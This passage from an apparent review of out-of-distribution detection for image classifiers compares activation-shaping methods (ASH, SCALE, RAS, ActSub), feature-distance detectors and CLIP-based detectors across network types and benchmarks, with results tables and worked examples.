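| ASH-P | 50.32 | 89.04 | 57.15 | 87.34 |
| ASH-B | 22.73 | 95.06 | 35.66 | 92.13 |
| ASH-S | 22.80 | 95.12 | 38.67 | 90.95 |

On ResNet-50, ASH-B and ASH-S each accept well under half as many OOD images as energy does. Their averages are tied, but ASH-S is much better on Textures, where it accepts 11.9% of images and ASH-B accepts 21.2%. ASH-B is better on the scene photographs of SUN and Places, where ASH-S also does worse than ReAct. On MobileNet, DICE combined with ReAct does better than every version of ASH, though Djurisic and colleagues tried several settings for that combination and reported the best result.

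Even among convolutional networks, the right setting varies. ASH-S with p = 90 lowered FPR95 from 50.4% to 30.3% on DenseNet-121 but only from 54.3% to 52.1% on VGG-16. ASH-B with p = 65 lowered it to 32.2% on VGG-16 but only to 47.1% on DenseNet-121.

One of their side experiments helps show where the gain comes from. They replaced the surviving activations with random numbers between 0 and 10. With p = 65, FPR95 on ResNet-50 was still 45.4%, 13 points better than energy on the untouched features, so the choice of surviving features must carry a good deal of information by itself. They write that this random version consistently beats the simple baselines, but with p = 90 its FPR95 was 59.4%, slightly worse than energy.

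Replacing the separate threshold for each image with a single threshold from the training data raised ASH-S's FPR95 from 22.8% to 54.7%, almost the level of energy. Scaling by s₁/s₂ instead of its exponential also raised FPR95, to 36.7%. The linear factor restores the sum of the surviving activations to its original value, while the exponential gives flat vectors a larger total.

ASH also has to be applied late in the network. ASH-S with p = 90 accepted 98.5% of OOD images and reduced classification accuracy to 5% when applied in the third of ResNet-50's four blocks. The same setting lowers accuracy only from 76.1% to 75.0% after the last pooling layer, where Djurisic and colleagues normally apply it. A user can avoid even that loss by running the final layer twice, taking the label from the original features and the score from the shaped ones. This adds little computation because the backbone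 runs only once.

### SCALE and the case against pruning

Djurisic and colleagues had no firm explanation for their results. They conjectured that large networks produce redundant features and that pruning cleans them up, and they invited others to find out more. Xu and colleagues took up the question and concluded that the cleaning does harm and the scaling does all the good. Their own method, SCALE, keeps every activation and multiplies them all by the ASH-S factor:

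z′ = W(eʳ · a) + b, with r = Q/Q_p

Here a is the feature vector, W and b are the final layer's weights and biases, Q is the sum of all activations, and Q_p is the sum of those above the p-th percentile.

The argument depends on Q_p/Q, the share of the total held by the largest activations. Xu and colleagues model activations as a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values replaced by zero. If one ignores the replacement, the share is

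Q_p/Q ≈ (1 − p)(1 + C(p) · σ/μ)

with p written as a fraction, and C(p) the average height of the curve's top portion above the mean, in standard deviations. A higher μ/σ thus means a smaller share at the top. If ID images have the higher μ/σ, pruning removes a larger part of their total and, on this account, lowers their energy score more than that of OOD images. Scaling does the reverse because r is the inverse of the share.

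The SCALE paper tested scaling and pruning separately on ResNet-50 while varying the percentile p. Scaling alone raised AUROC until p reached about 85, while pruning alone lowered it steadily. ASH-S, which does both, fell in between. The paper then compared SCALE with other methods on the near-OOD and far-OOD sets of the OpenOOD benchmark.

| Method (ResNet-50) | Near-OOD FPR95 | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD FPR95 | Far-OOD AUROC | ID accuracy |
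|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 65.67 | 76.02 | 51.47 | 85.23 | 76.18 |
| Energy | 68.56 | 75.89 | 38.40 | 89.47 | 76.18 |
| ReAct | 66.75 | 77.38 | 26.31 | 93.67 | 75.58 |
| ASH-S | 62.03 | 79.63 | 16.86 | 96.47 | 75.51 |
| SCALE | 59.76 | 81.36 | 16.53 | 96.53 | 76.18 |

Leaving out the pruning helps a little on near-OOD images and makes almost no difference on far-OOD images. It also preserves accuracy, because multiplying all the features by the same positive number keeps the logits in the same order, if the biases are negligible. In the table, most of the progress since MSP has been on far-OOD images, and even SCALE accepts six in ten near-OOD images as in-distribution.

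Xu and colleagues make a good case for scaling, but their claim that pruning hurts is harder to accept. ASH-P only prunes, and in the 2022 results its FPR95 was eight points lower than that of energy. Guglielmo and Masana also found that ASH-P did better than energy, with an average AUROC of 85.4% compared with 84.0%. They used ResNet-50 and the same five OOD sets as Xu and colleagues, so the choice of sets doesn't explain the disagreement.

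*Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Zhao and colleagues (2024), offers a possible explanation. On ResNet-50, they found that small activations tend to have negative weights for the top class, which lowers its logit. These weights were more negative on average for ImageNet images than for iNaturalist images, so removing the small activations can raise the top logit more for ID images. Xu and colleagues did not account for this effect because they assumed that the logits fall in proportion to the activations removed.

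The assumption about μ/σ also has problems. Guglielmo and Masana measured the ratio in OpenOOD's four main set-ups, whose ID datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 (a 200-class subset of ImageNet) and ImageNet. The ratio was higher for ID images in only one set-up. According to the theory, pruning should beat scaling over a broad range of p in the other three.

| Average AUROC | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
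|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 90.00 | 80.15 | 87.51 | 84.03 |
| ASH-P | 89.47 | 80.34 | 88.02 | 85.44 |
| ASH-S | 82.90 | 81.52 | 90.51 | 89.68 |
| SCALE | 85.18 | 81.29 | 90.29 | 90.42 |

Pruning beats scaling only on CIFAR-10. SCALE improves on energy in the other three set-ups, but at least two of them violate the condition its theory assumes, so the theory can't fully explain why it works. The failure on CIFAR-10 does fit the reversed shape of the activations there, which makes scaling favour OOD images. Yet Xu and colleagues reported a clear gain on CIFAR-10 using a DenseNet and different OOD sets, with FPR95 falling from 26.6% for energy to 12.6% for SCALE. Anyone using SCALE on a new network would have to test it there first.

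### Transformers and other backbones

Zhao and colleagues ran the shaping methods on eight ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, MobileNet, vision transformers (ViT and Swin), and MLP-Mixers, which use neither convolutions nor attention. The table shows AUROC for five of them, averaged over eight OOD sets.

| Method | ResNet-50 | MobileNet | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MLP-Mixer-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.3 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 77.3 | 80.3 |
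| Energy | 81.0 | 82.8 | 67.7 | 60.1 | 78.4 |
| DICE | 83.6 | 84.6 | 71.3 | 50.1 | 80.6 |
| ReAct | 86.5 | 85.4 | 76.9 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| ASH-P | 83.0 | 83.8 | 21.2 | 22.1 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 88.6 | 88.3 | 46.7 | 49.9 | 21.7 |
| ASH-S | 90.3 | 88.2 | 18.5 | 19.3 | 33.9 |

ASH-S is the best of these methods on ResNet-50 and the worst on both transformers. Its FPR95 rises from 34.7% on ResNet-50 to 99.5% on ViT-B/16, where it accepts nearly every OOD image as in-distribution. Its AUROC there is 18.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, which means it usually ranks OOD images as more in-distribution than the in-distribution images. Reversing the ranking would give 81.5%, better than MSP, so the shaped features still contain information about which images are OOD. MSP, the oldest method in the table, changes little between backbones.

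Guglielmo and Masana tuned each method on held-out OOD data and still got an AUROC of 22.7% for ASH-S on ViT-B/16. This suggests that Zhao and colleagues' poor results weren't due only to their settings of p, which they took from the original papers, where most of the work was on convolutional networks.

A better explanation is that these backbones produce negative activations before the final layer, because they use smoother functions than the ReLU or apply none at the end. The scaling factor depends on the ratio r = Q/Q_p, where Q is the sum of all activations and Q_p is the sum of the top ones. If all activations are positive, Q_p can't exceed Q, so r is at least 1 and the factor always amplifies the features. Negative activations can push r below 1. For example, if the top activations sum to 5 and the whole vector sums to −1, r is −0.2 and the factor is 0.82, which shrinks the features.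 Guglielmo and Masana trace the failures of ASH-S and SCALE to this ratio.

Their own results suggest that pruning does more of the damage.

| Average AUROC on ImageNet | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-T | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 76.8 | 69.4 | 59.4 | 72.4 |
| ReAct | 84.3 | 77.9 | 80.9 | 79.1 |
| ASH-P | 63.2 | 31.7 | 16.9 | 22.3 |
| ASH-S | 56.2 | 32.6 | 26.9 | 22.7 |
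| SCALE | 59.1 | 60.1 | 65.2 | 68.6 |

ASH-P doesn't use the ratio, yet its performance collapses on ViT-B/16 and both ConvNeXt networks. SCALE uses the ratio without pruning, and it does moderately worse than energy on three of the networks and better on ConvNeXt-B. Pruning everything below the 90th percentile removes the weakest activations when all of them are positive, but when some are negative, it also removes the most strongly negative ones, which may matter to the classifier as much as the most positive ones. Djurisic and colleagues considered this distinction and chose to prune by value instead of magnitude because, where they applied ASH, negative activations were either absent or about to become zero anyway.

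ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, so the split between convolutional networks and transformers doesn't determine where activation shaping works. Guglielmo and Masana examined ten of the most accurate ImageNet classifiers on a public leaderboard and found that only two, a RegNet and a ResNet-152, guarantee non-negative activations. Most of the 2022 evidence for ASH therefore comes from a kind of network that is now a minority among the most accurate classifiers.

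The sign of the activations doesn't explain everything either. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, ASH-S had a lower AUROC than energy (91.1% against 97.2%), but it didn't reverse the ranking of in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. ASH-B is even less predictable. It scored 21.7% on MLP-Mixer-B and 83.2% on the larger MLP-Mixer-L, where it was the best method tested.

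### Shaping rules meant to work on more networks

Zhao and colleagues tried to derive the shaping rule from each network's own data. They divide the range of activation values into 100 intervals and measure how much the activations in each interval contribute, on average, to the top logit of ID images. At test time, they multiply every activation by a number proportional to its interval's average contribution. This number is negative for intervals that lower the top logit on average. On ResNet-50, these intervals include small activations, so the rule flips their sign, whereas ASH sets them to zero.

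The rule needs no OOD images, and its AUROC averaged 83.2% over the eight backbones, compared with 78.5% for MSP, 81.3% for ReAct and 38.3% for ASH-S. On ResNet-50 it did slightly worse than ASH-S (88.1% against 90.3%). Its FPR95 was only modestly lower than MSP's (65.5% against 69.9%), so even a rule that works across backbones accepts most OOD images in this mix of test sets when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images.

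Guglielmo and Masana went further with Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), which sorts the activations of each training image and averages them rank by rank to get a typical profile. For a new image, RAS replaces the largest activation with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second, and so on. Every image then has the same set of values, and only their positions differ. This removes any information about whether the original vector was flat or spiked, and negative activations cause no trouble because only the order matters.

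With energy as the score, RAS raised AUROC from 72.4% to 81.5% on ViT-B/16 and from 59.4% to 84.9% on ConvNeXt-B. It had the lowest FPR95 of the shaping methods in seven of eight combinations of data and network, and the highest AUROC in five. It was clearly behind only on ResNet-50, where its AUROC was 86.6% and SCALE's was 90.4%. Flatness is evidently a useful signal on that network, and RAS discards it.

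RAS also improves detection in a different way from the one described for SCALE. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the gap between the average energy scores of ID and OOD images narrowed from about 4.9 to 4.4, but the scores became less spread out, with the standard deviation for ID images falling from 4.4 to 3.1. As a result, the two groups overlapped less.

Zöngür, Hesse and Roth (2025), in *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, identify another weakness in shaping. A change to the features can alter which activations are largest without changing any logit. ASH may therefore prune different features from two images with identical logits and give them different scores.

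Their method, ActSub, splits the features in two before doing anything else. It applies singular value decomposition, a standard way of ranking a matrix's directions by how strongly it responds to them, to the weights of the final layer. The strongest k directions form the "decisive" part of the features and the rest form the "insignificant" part. ActSub chooses k so that the two parts have about the same average length on training images. It then computes two scores:

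- It shapes the decisive part and computes energy from it, which Zöngür and colleagues found most useful for near-OOD images.
- It compares the insignificant part with those of a random tenth of the training images, using the angle between the vectors, and averages the closest matches. This works best for far-OOD images.

The final score multiplies the two, after raising the second to a power tuned on validation data. Zöngür and colleagues argue that training pulls the decisive features of all images, including OOD ones, towards the known classes but leaves the insignificant part nearly untouched, so that part should still reflect how unusual the input is. They report better results than earlier methods on near-OOD and far-OOD tests, particularly the near-OOD ones. ResNet-50 had the most room for improvement there, given that ASH-S already accepted only 12% of the Textures images.

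The tradeoff is that ActSub is more complex than ASH, because it needs stored features from the training set and a tuned balance between its two scores. The split also doesn't remove the problem with signs. Projecting non-negative activations onto the decisive directions can produce negative entries, so a scaling factor computed from them can fall below e, even on a ResNet.

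## What do feature distances and text labels add?

A feature distance compares an image's features with those of the training images, so it can detect differences that the final layer discards. Detectors built on CLIP compare the image with text labels instead, and some add labels for things outside the known classes. Each approach improves detection greatly on some networks and data sets and worsens it on others.

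### The Mahalanobis distance

The simplest feature distance is the distance from a new image's features to the nearest class average. It treats all directions alike, although features vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by dividing by the usual variation in each direction.

Lee, Lee and colleagues proposed it as a detector in 2018. If φ(x) is an image's feature vector, the detector needs two things from the training set:

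μ_c = the average of φ(x) over the training images of class c

Σ = the average of (φ(x) − μ_c)(φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ over all training images, each with the mean of its own class

Σ is the covariance matrix. It records how much the features vary around their class means and how they vary together. The distance to class c and the final score are

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

score = −min_c d_c(x)

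The formula follows from assuming that each class's features have a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution around the class mean. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is −d_c(x)/2 plus a term that depends only on Σ. If all classes share one Σ, that term is the same for every class and image, so the smallest distance corresponds to the highest density. Sharing Σ is also necessary in practice. An ImageNet class has at most 1,300 training images, fewer than ResNet-50's 2,048 features, so a covariance matrix estimated from a single class would have no inverse.

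Suppose there are only two features and two equally common classes, with means at (0, 0) and (10, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a standard deviation of 3 and the second a standard deviation of 1. Image A lies at (4, 0) and image B at (0, 3).

| | A at (4, 0) | B at (0, 3) | Looks stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance to the nearest mean | 4 | 3 | A |
| Mahalanobis distance d_c | 4²/3² = 1.8 | 3²/1² = 9 | B |
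| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 1.7 | −0.7 | A |

A is further from the class mean, but its displacement is only 1.3 standard deviations, while B's is three.

The last row shows relative Mahalanobis, a variant that Ren, Fort and colleagues proposed in 2021 for near-OOD images. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the classes, and subtracts the distance to it. In the example, this Gaussian has its mean at (5, 0) and a variance of 34 in the first feature (9 within the classes and 25 between them) and 1 in the second. A's distance to it is 0.03 and B's is 9.7.

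B's displacement adds 9 to both distances and cancels out, so B gets the same score as an image exactly at the class mean. A is displaced in the direction that separates the classes and keeps nearly all of its distance. Discounting displacements like B's makes sense for near-OOD images, because an unknown fish shares most features with the training photographs and differs mainly in those that distinguish one animal from another. But relative Mahalanobis can miss images like B.

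### Nearest neighbours and ViM

The k-nearest-neighbour detector, which Sun, Ming and colleagues proposed in 2022, doesn't assume that the features of each class follow a particular distribution. It scales every training image's feature vector to unit length and stores it. It scales a new image's feature vector the same way, and the score is minus the distance from that vector to the k-th closest stored one. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so the score depends only on the angle.

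A class can then consist of several separate clumps, which a single mean would represent badly. But the method needs much more memory. A million vectors of 2,048 four-byte numbers take up about 8 GB, while the means and covariance matrix for 1,000 classes fit in 25 MB.

ViM turns the residual r(x), the part of a feature vector outside the main directions of the training data, into a "virtual" logit for an imaginary extra class:

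virtual logit = α‖r(x)‖

The constant α scales the virtual logit to match the largest real logit on average over training images. The softmax probability of the extra class is the OOD score. Ranking images by this probability is equivalent to ranking them by the log-sum-exp of the real logits minus α‖r(x)‖, so ViM is in effect the energy score with a penalty for unfamiliar features. For example, if α is 4 and two images both have a log-sum-exp of 12, the energy score can't separate them. But if their residuals have lengths 2 and 3, their virtual logits are 8 and 12, and the extra class gets probabilities of 2% and 50%.

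### Why the Mahalanobis distance came back

The Mahalanobis detector did well on CIFAR but badly on ImageNet with ResNet-50. It was later among the best detectors on some vision transformers, but not on others. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compares two transformers pretrained on ImageNet-21K, using test images from NINCO, a set of photographs that people had checked to exclude ImageNet objects. FPR95 was 31.3% with a ViT-B/16 trained with the augreg recipe. It was 58.2% with SwinV2-B, although SwinV2-B is the more accurate classifier (87.1% against 84.5%).

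They trace the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors. If a class formed a Gaussian cloud in a space of 1,024 dimensions, its vectors would all have nearly the same length, because the random variations in so many directions average out. The augreg network's features behave roughly like this. SwinV2-B's lengths vary widely within and between classes, and long vectors get large distances whether the image is ID or OOD. Many OOD images produce short vectors, so the detector accepts them as ID. This also explains why earlier tests found that the detector often accepts plain black or single-colour images, which barely activate the network and therefore produce short vectors.

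Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances:

φ(x) → φ(x) / ‖φ(x)‖

Scaling feature vectors to unit length can correct the ranking of ID and OOD images. If a class has its mean at (3, 0) and a variance of 1 in every direction, an ID image with features at (6, 0) has a squared distance of 9 from the mean, because its feature vector points in the same direction but is twice as long. An OOD image with features at (1.5, 1.5) points 45 degrees away, yet its squared distance is only 4.5. At unit length, the ID image coincides with the mean and the OOD image does not, so the ID image is now closer.

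Normalising also makes the assumption of a shared covariance more realistic. Müller and Hein measured how far the variances of single classes deviate from the shared one. The deviation fell from 0.26 to 0.12 for SwinV2-B and from 0.24 to 0.15 for DeiT3, another transformer, but stayed at 0.05 for the augreg network, where it was already low. Across 44 ImageNet models, they found that normalising consistently improved the Mahalanobis detector. With a ConvNeXtV2-L, the normalised detector had an FPR95 of 18.4% on NINCO, which they report as a new best.

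The method's recovery has several causes. Some newer networks have features that fit the Gaussian assumption, and normalising corrects many of the others. ResNet-50's features fit it poorly, probably because they can't be negative and have a long tail of large values. The method also compares better on transformers because activation shaping, which works so well on ResNet-50, often fails on them. Pretraining on more classes may help too, but the SwinV2-B result shows that it isn't enough on its own.

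### The training recipe changes the ranking

The best detector can also differ between two networks with the same architecture. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested this on 56 ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet using different recipes. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each classifier, with eight OOD sets that ranged from near-OOD photographs to handwritten digits and synthetic images. The table shows averages over all detectors and sets for a few of the recipes, taken from the paper's supplement.

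| Training recipe | ID accuracy | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest adversarial training | 54.55 | 70.62 | 73.24 |
| Original ResNet-50 recipe | 76.19 | 89.07 | 42.05 |
| AugMix (combines distorted copies of one image) | 77.63 | 89.72 | 40.78 |
| MixUp (blends two images and their labels) | 77.55 | 84.13 | 52.89 |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.62 | 79.65 | 58.89 |
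| TorchVision 2 (MixUp, CutMix and more) | 80.92 | 74.33 | 62.90 |

More accurate classifiers also tend to be better OOD detectors here, as earlier studies had found, but only up to the accuracy of the original recipe. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.38 up to that point and −0.08 above it. All ten "improved" recipes, which are designed to raise accuracy, have a lower average AUROC than the original, and their mean is 81.7%.

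AugMix and MixUp produce almost equally accurate classifiers, yet their AUROCs differ by more than five points, so accuracy itself doesn't seem to be the cause. Krumpl and colleagues found that MixUp, CutMix and TorchVision 2 compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so ID and OOD images overlap more. Theloss also depends on the detector, since ReAct and SCALE lose a lot at high accuracy while GEN loses very little. Outdated settings can't explain the losses, because Krumpl and colleagues retuned the detectors for each network on a validation set with OOD images.

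The choice of detector alone accounts for only 7% of the variation in AUROC, the choice of network for 10%, and the combination of the two for 21%. The kind of OOD image accounts for 34%. When the near-OOD sets, on which nearly every detector does poorly, are left out, the combination's share rises to about a third. A ranking of detectors obtained on the original ResNet-50 is therefore a poor guide to their ranking on a ResNet-50 downloaded today with newer weights.

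Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, varied the architecture as well. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, and fine-tuned a vision transformer on four sets of small images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and TinyImageNet), with three training methods. They sorted the OOD sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the ID images, as measured by CLIP. Because many differences between detectors are too small to matter, they used rank tests to find the group of detectors statistically indistinguishable from the best in each case.

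On the convolutional network, scores based on the margins between classes did best on near-OOD images. On images further from the training data, geometric methods such as NNGuide, which combines nearest neighbours with the classifier's output, caught up. On the transformers, most of the leading scores measured how badly the main directions of the training data reconstruct an image's features, which is the idea behind ViM's residual.

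They then asked whether someone could choose a detector without any OOD images. Their predictor uses eight measurements of neural collapse, the tendency of a trained network to give all images of a class nearly the same features. They fitted it on VGG-13 and applied it to ResNet-18, where it produced a shortlist of detectors for each network. The best detector on the shortlist came much closer to the best available one than any fixed choice did, cutting the average shortfall by 55–80%. The result is promising, but a user still has to pick one detector from the shortlist, and they tested only a transfer between two convolutional networks on small images.

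### Resampling the reference images

Feature distances have a further source of error because the class means are estimates. A different sample of training images would shift the means slightly, which could move an image near the threshold to the other side. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured how far scores move for this reason. They resampled the reference set with replacement, keeping the number of images per class the same, and recomputed each test image's score 200 times. They call the standard deviation of these scores the verdict instability.

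For a distance to the nearest class mean, the instability is approximately

T(x) ≈ σ_c(u) / √n_c

where n_c is the number of reference images in the nearest class and σ_c(u) is the spread of that class in the direction u from its mean to the test image. Their detector also has a penalty based on the distance to the overall mean, but on ImageNet this hardly matters. The table gives the average instability on ImageNet with a self-supervised vision transformer.

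| Reference images per class | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average verdict instability | 1.070 | 0.797 | 0.584 | 0.424 | 0.304 |

Sixteen times as many images should cut the instability to a quarter, but it falls only to 28% because resampling sometimes changes which class mean is nearest.

If the scores are normally distributed, the chance that a verdict flips is Φ(−|s − t| / T), where s is the score, t the threshold, T the instability and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. Using the average instabilities from the table, an image whose score is 0.5 away from the threshold has a 32% chance of flipping with 25 images per class and a 5% chance with 400. Lee and Kang give the formula but didn't count actual flips.

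The effect matters most for rare classes. DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images, has seven classes with between 80 and 4,693 reference images each. If every class had the same spread, scores for the smallest class would be almost eight times as unstable as those for the largest.

With the Mahalanobis distance, setting aside the images with the most suspicious scores leaves verdicts that are less stable than those left after setting aside random images, by about 3% on ImageNet and 13% on DermaMNIST. Very unfamiliar images tend to lie in directions in which the classes vary little, so their scores barely change when the reference set changes, though a stable verdict can still be wrong.

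Lee and Kang resampled only their simple distance, so their figures don't measure the instability of Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours or ViM. The full Mahalanobis score could be less stable than the simple distance because it also depends on an estimated covariance matrix.

### Comparing an image with words

CLIP converts images and phrases into vectors in the same space. The cosine of the angle between an image vector and a text vector measures how well the image and phrase match. To classify an image, the user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the class whose phrase matches best. This is called zero-shot classification because it requires no training images of the classes.

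MCM (2022) treats these cosines as logits and takes their maximum softmax probability, with an adjustable temperature T. The cosines for one image differ little, so at T = 1 the softmax is almost linear. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) shows that MCM then ranks images almost exactly by the gap between the largest cosine and the average, as ODIN does with logits at a high temperature. A variant, GL-MCM, also compares parts of the image with the class names.

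MCM can only ask how well an image fits the known names. NegLabel (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) also supplies names that the image might fit better. It takes about 10,000 words from WordNet, a large dictionary database, choosing ones whose text vectors are far from those of the ID classes. If ℓ_c is the image's cosine with the name of ID class c and n_j its cosine with negative name j, the basic score is

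NegLabel = Σ_c exp(ℓ_c/τ) / [Σ_c exp(ℓ_c/τ) + Σⱼ exp(nⱼ/τ)]

with a small temperature τ, usually 0.01. This is the share of the softmax probability that goes to ID names.

Suppose the ID classes are "goldfish" and "tabby cat" and the negative names are "cathedral" and "stapler". The cosines here are made up.

| Image | goldfish | tabby cat | cathedral | stapler | MCM (T = 1) | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
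| Goldfish | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.520 | 0.9999 |
| Cathedral | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.505 | 0.13 |
| Denison barb | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.515 | 0.9995 |

NegLabel clearly rejects the cathedral because the image matches a negative name slightly better than any ID name and the low temperature magnifies the difference. It doesn't reject the barb, which looks more like a goldfish than a cathedral or a stapler. Adding "barb" as a negative name, with a cosine of 0.29 to the image, would reduce the fish's score to 0.05.

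EOE (Cao and colleagues, 2024) looks for such names by prompting a large language model for things that look like the ID classes but are not among them. Its score takes the softmax over all the names and subtracts a fraction of the highest outlier probability from the highest ID probability. EOE needs no OOD images, but it depends on the language model producing names for the right kind of thing.

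### ImageNet-X

*A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) introduces ImageNet-X, a test for cases like the barb. It divides ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 500 ID and 500 OOD classes, splitting up groups that share a parent in WordNet. For example, Dalmatians are ID and Great Pyrenees dogs are OOD. Both sets of images come from ImageNet, so a detector can't succeed by noticing a different photographic style. The table gives AUROC for ImageNet-X and for the more usual tests, in which all 1,000 classes are ID.

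| Method | Common OOD sets | Hard OOD sets | ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 90.52 | 63.72 | 74.32 |
| GL-MCM | 92.08 | 67.43 | 75.36 |
| NegLabel | 94.83 | 70.44 | 72.15 |
| EOE | 93.11 | 67.85 | 77.07 |
| CLIPN | 93.76 | 82.51 | 77.08 |
| NegPrompt | 92.73 | 76.91 | 80.95 |

NegLabel is the best of these methods on the common sets and the worst on ImageNet-X, where its negative names make it worse than plain MCM. This is probably because it selects words that are far from the ID classes, while every OOD class in ImageNet-X is closely related to some of them. EOE's suggestions add almost three points to MCM's result. CLIPN and NegPrompt are trained further to recognize images that don't match a name, and NegPrompt, which sees 16 images of each ID class, performs better.

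Noda and colleagues then added drawings, corrupted images and other variants to both the ID and OOD halves. Every method's AUROC fell, to 68.5% for NegLabel and 75.1% for NegPrompt, but the methods' ranking barely changed (rank correlation 0.90).

The ranking changed again on more specialised images. On camera-trap images of animal species, NegLabel did best at 78.7% and NegPrompt worst at 57.6%. On satellite images of buildings and land use, all methods scored between 51% and 57%, hardly better than guessing. CLIP also struggled to classify the ID classes, with a zero-shot accuracy of 20% on the satellite images and 8% on the camera traps. Training on a few examples per class raised accuracy on the camera traps to as much as 45%, but none of the methods trained this way detected unknown species as well as MCM did without training.

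### Seventeen domains

De la Jara and colleagues tested more broadly whether rankings transfer by running seven detectors on CLIP with 17 ID data sets. The table gives FPR95 for four detectors and six of the data sets. The last two rows cover 16 sets, because one of the 17 overlapped with its OOD images.

| ID data set | MaxLogit | MCM | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 75 | 61 | 96 | 47 |
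| CUB-200 (bird species) | 2 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 61 | 98 | 0 | 38 |
| Infograph (infographic-style pictures) | 100 | 87 | 81 | 49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65 | 83 | 39 | 89 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 24 | 32 | 0 | 70 |
| Mean | 51.3 | 55.8 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
| Worst | 100 | 98 | 96 | 89 |

Each of the seven detectors accepted more than 80% of the OOD images as in-distribution on at least one data set. Mahalanobis had the best average but failed on ImageNet, while NegLabel was best on ImageNet but failed on CIFAR-100 and MNIST. The best detector also depends on the model. When De la Jara and colleagues replaced CLIP with one of two similar models, the best of the five detectors that use only class names changed in seven of 13 comparisons.

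They explain the reversals by separating two kinds of information in the cosines: the level, which is how well the image matches its best name, and the sharpness, which is how far that match exceeds the average. MaxLogit uses the level, and MCM uses only the sharpness. With ImageNet's 1,000 varied names, an ID image usually has one clear winner, so sharpness works well. With the 200 bird species in CUB-200, an ID image matches many names about equally, but any bird matches them better than a photograph of something else does, so the level works better. The claim by Liang, Hou and colleagues that MSP generally beats MaxLogit on CLIP therefore holds for ImageNet but not for CUB-200. On satellite images, even ID images match no name much better than the others, and MCM is nearly useless.

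NegLabel's failures have a different cause. Its procedure for choosing negative names is supposed to adapt to the ID classes, but it chose 90–93% of the same words for the other data sets as for ImageNet. Compared with MCM, those words reduced FPR95 by 13 points on ImageNet but increased it by 7 points on CIFAR-100 and 38 on MNIST.

The audit's results are harder to interpret for 12 of the 17 ID sets, because these were tested against a shared pool of OOD photographs and nobody removed pictures that showed one of the ID classes. The reversals don't depend on this, because they also appear between ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, which have their own OOD sets. In a stricter comparison on five of the data sets, De la Jara and colleagues fitted the Mahalanobis detector on 1,000 unlabelled images, with CLIP guessing the classes, and got an FPR95 of 96.6% on ImageNet. ImageNet has 1,000 classes,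 so the detector had about one image per class, and the result is weak evidence of how it would perform if fitted on the whole labelled training set.

The proposed remedy, the Complementary Evidence Guard (CEG), combines an existing detector's score with the level and the sharpness. It converts each into a percentile among known ID images and uses the lowest of the three. An image at the 60th percentile for its original score and the 70th for sharpness, but the 2nd for level, gets a 2 and is likely to be flagged.

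On the five data sets of the stricter comparison, CEG reduced the average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5% for MCM and from 56.4% to 29.2% for NegLabel. Among five detectors that use only class names, it narrowed the gap between the best and worst from 30 points to about three, so the choice of detector mattered less. But De la Jara and colleagues had developed the method on smaller samples of the same five sets. When they applied it unchanged to the two other models, MCM's average still improved, but five of the ten individual results got worse, including both ImageNet tests on one of the models.

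## Do the benchmark gains survive cleaner tests?

Most of the ImageNet results so far come from the same kind of test. Researchers treat ImageNet's validation images as in-distribution and every image in some other collection as out-of-distribution (OOD). For several years the usual collections were plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and Places, and patterned surfaces from Textures. Those who assemble these collections mostly rely on class names or hired labellers to exclude ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The reported progress therefore depends on the assumptions that the OOD images contain none of those classes and that they differ from ImageNet in content, not just in source. Since 2023 several groups have checked both assumptions.

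### Known objects in images labelled unknown

A benchmark is contaminated when images it labels OOD contain ID objects. Some classes in the OOD set are ImageNet classes under another name, such as "hayfield" in Places, which corresponds to "hay" in ImageNet. Other classes are not in ImageNet, but some of their images show ImageNet objects, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures. A detector that recognises the zebra correctly gives the image a high score and accepts it as ID, but the benchmark counts this as an error.

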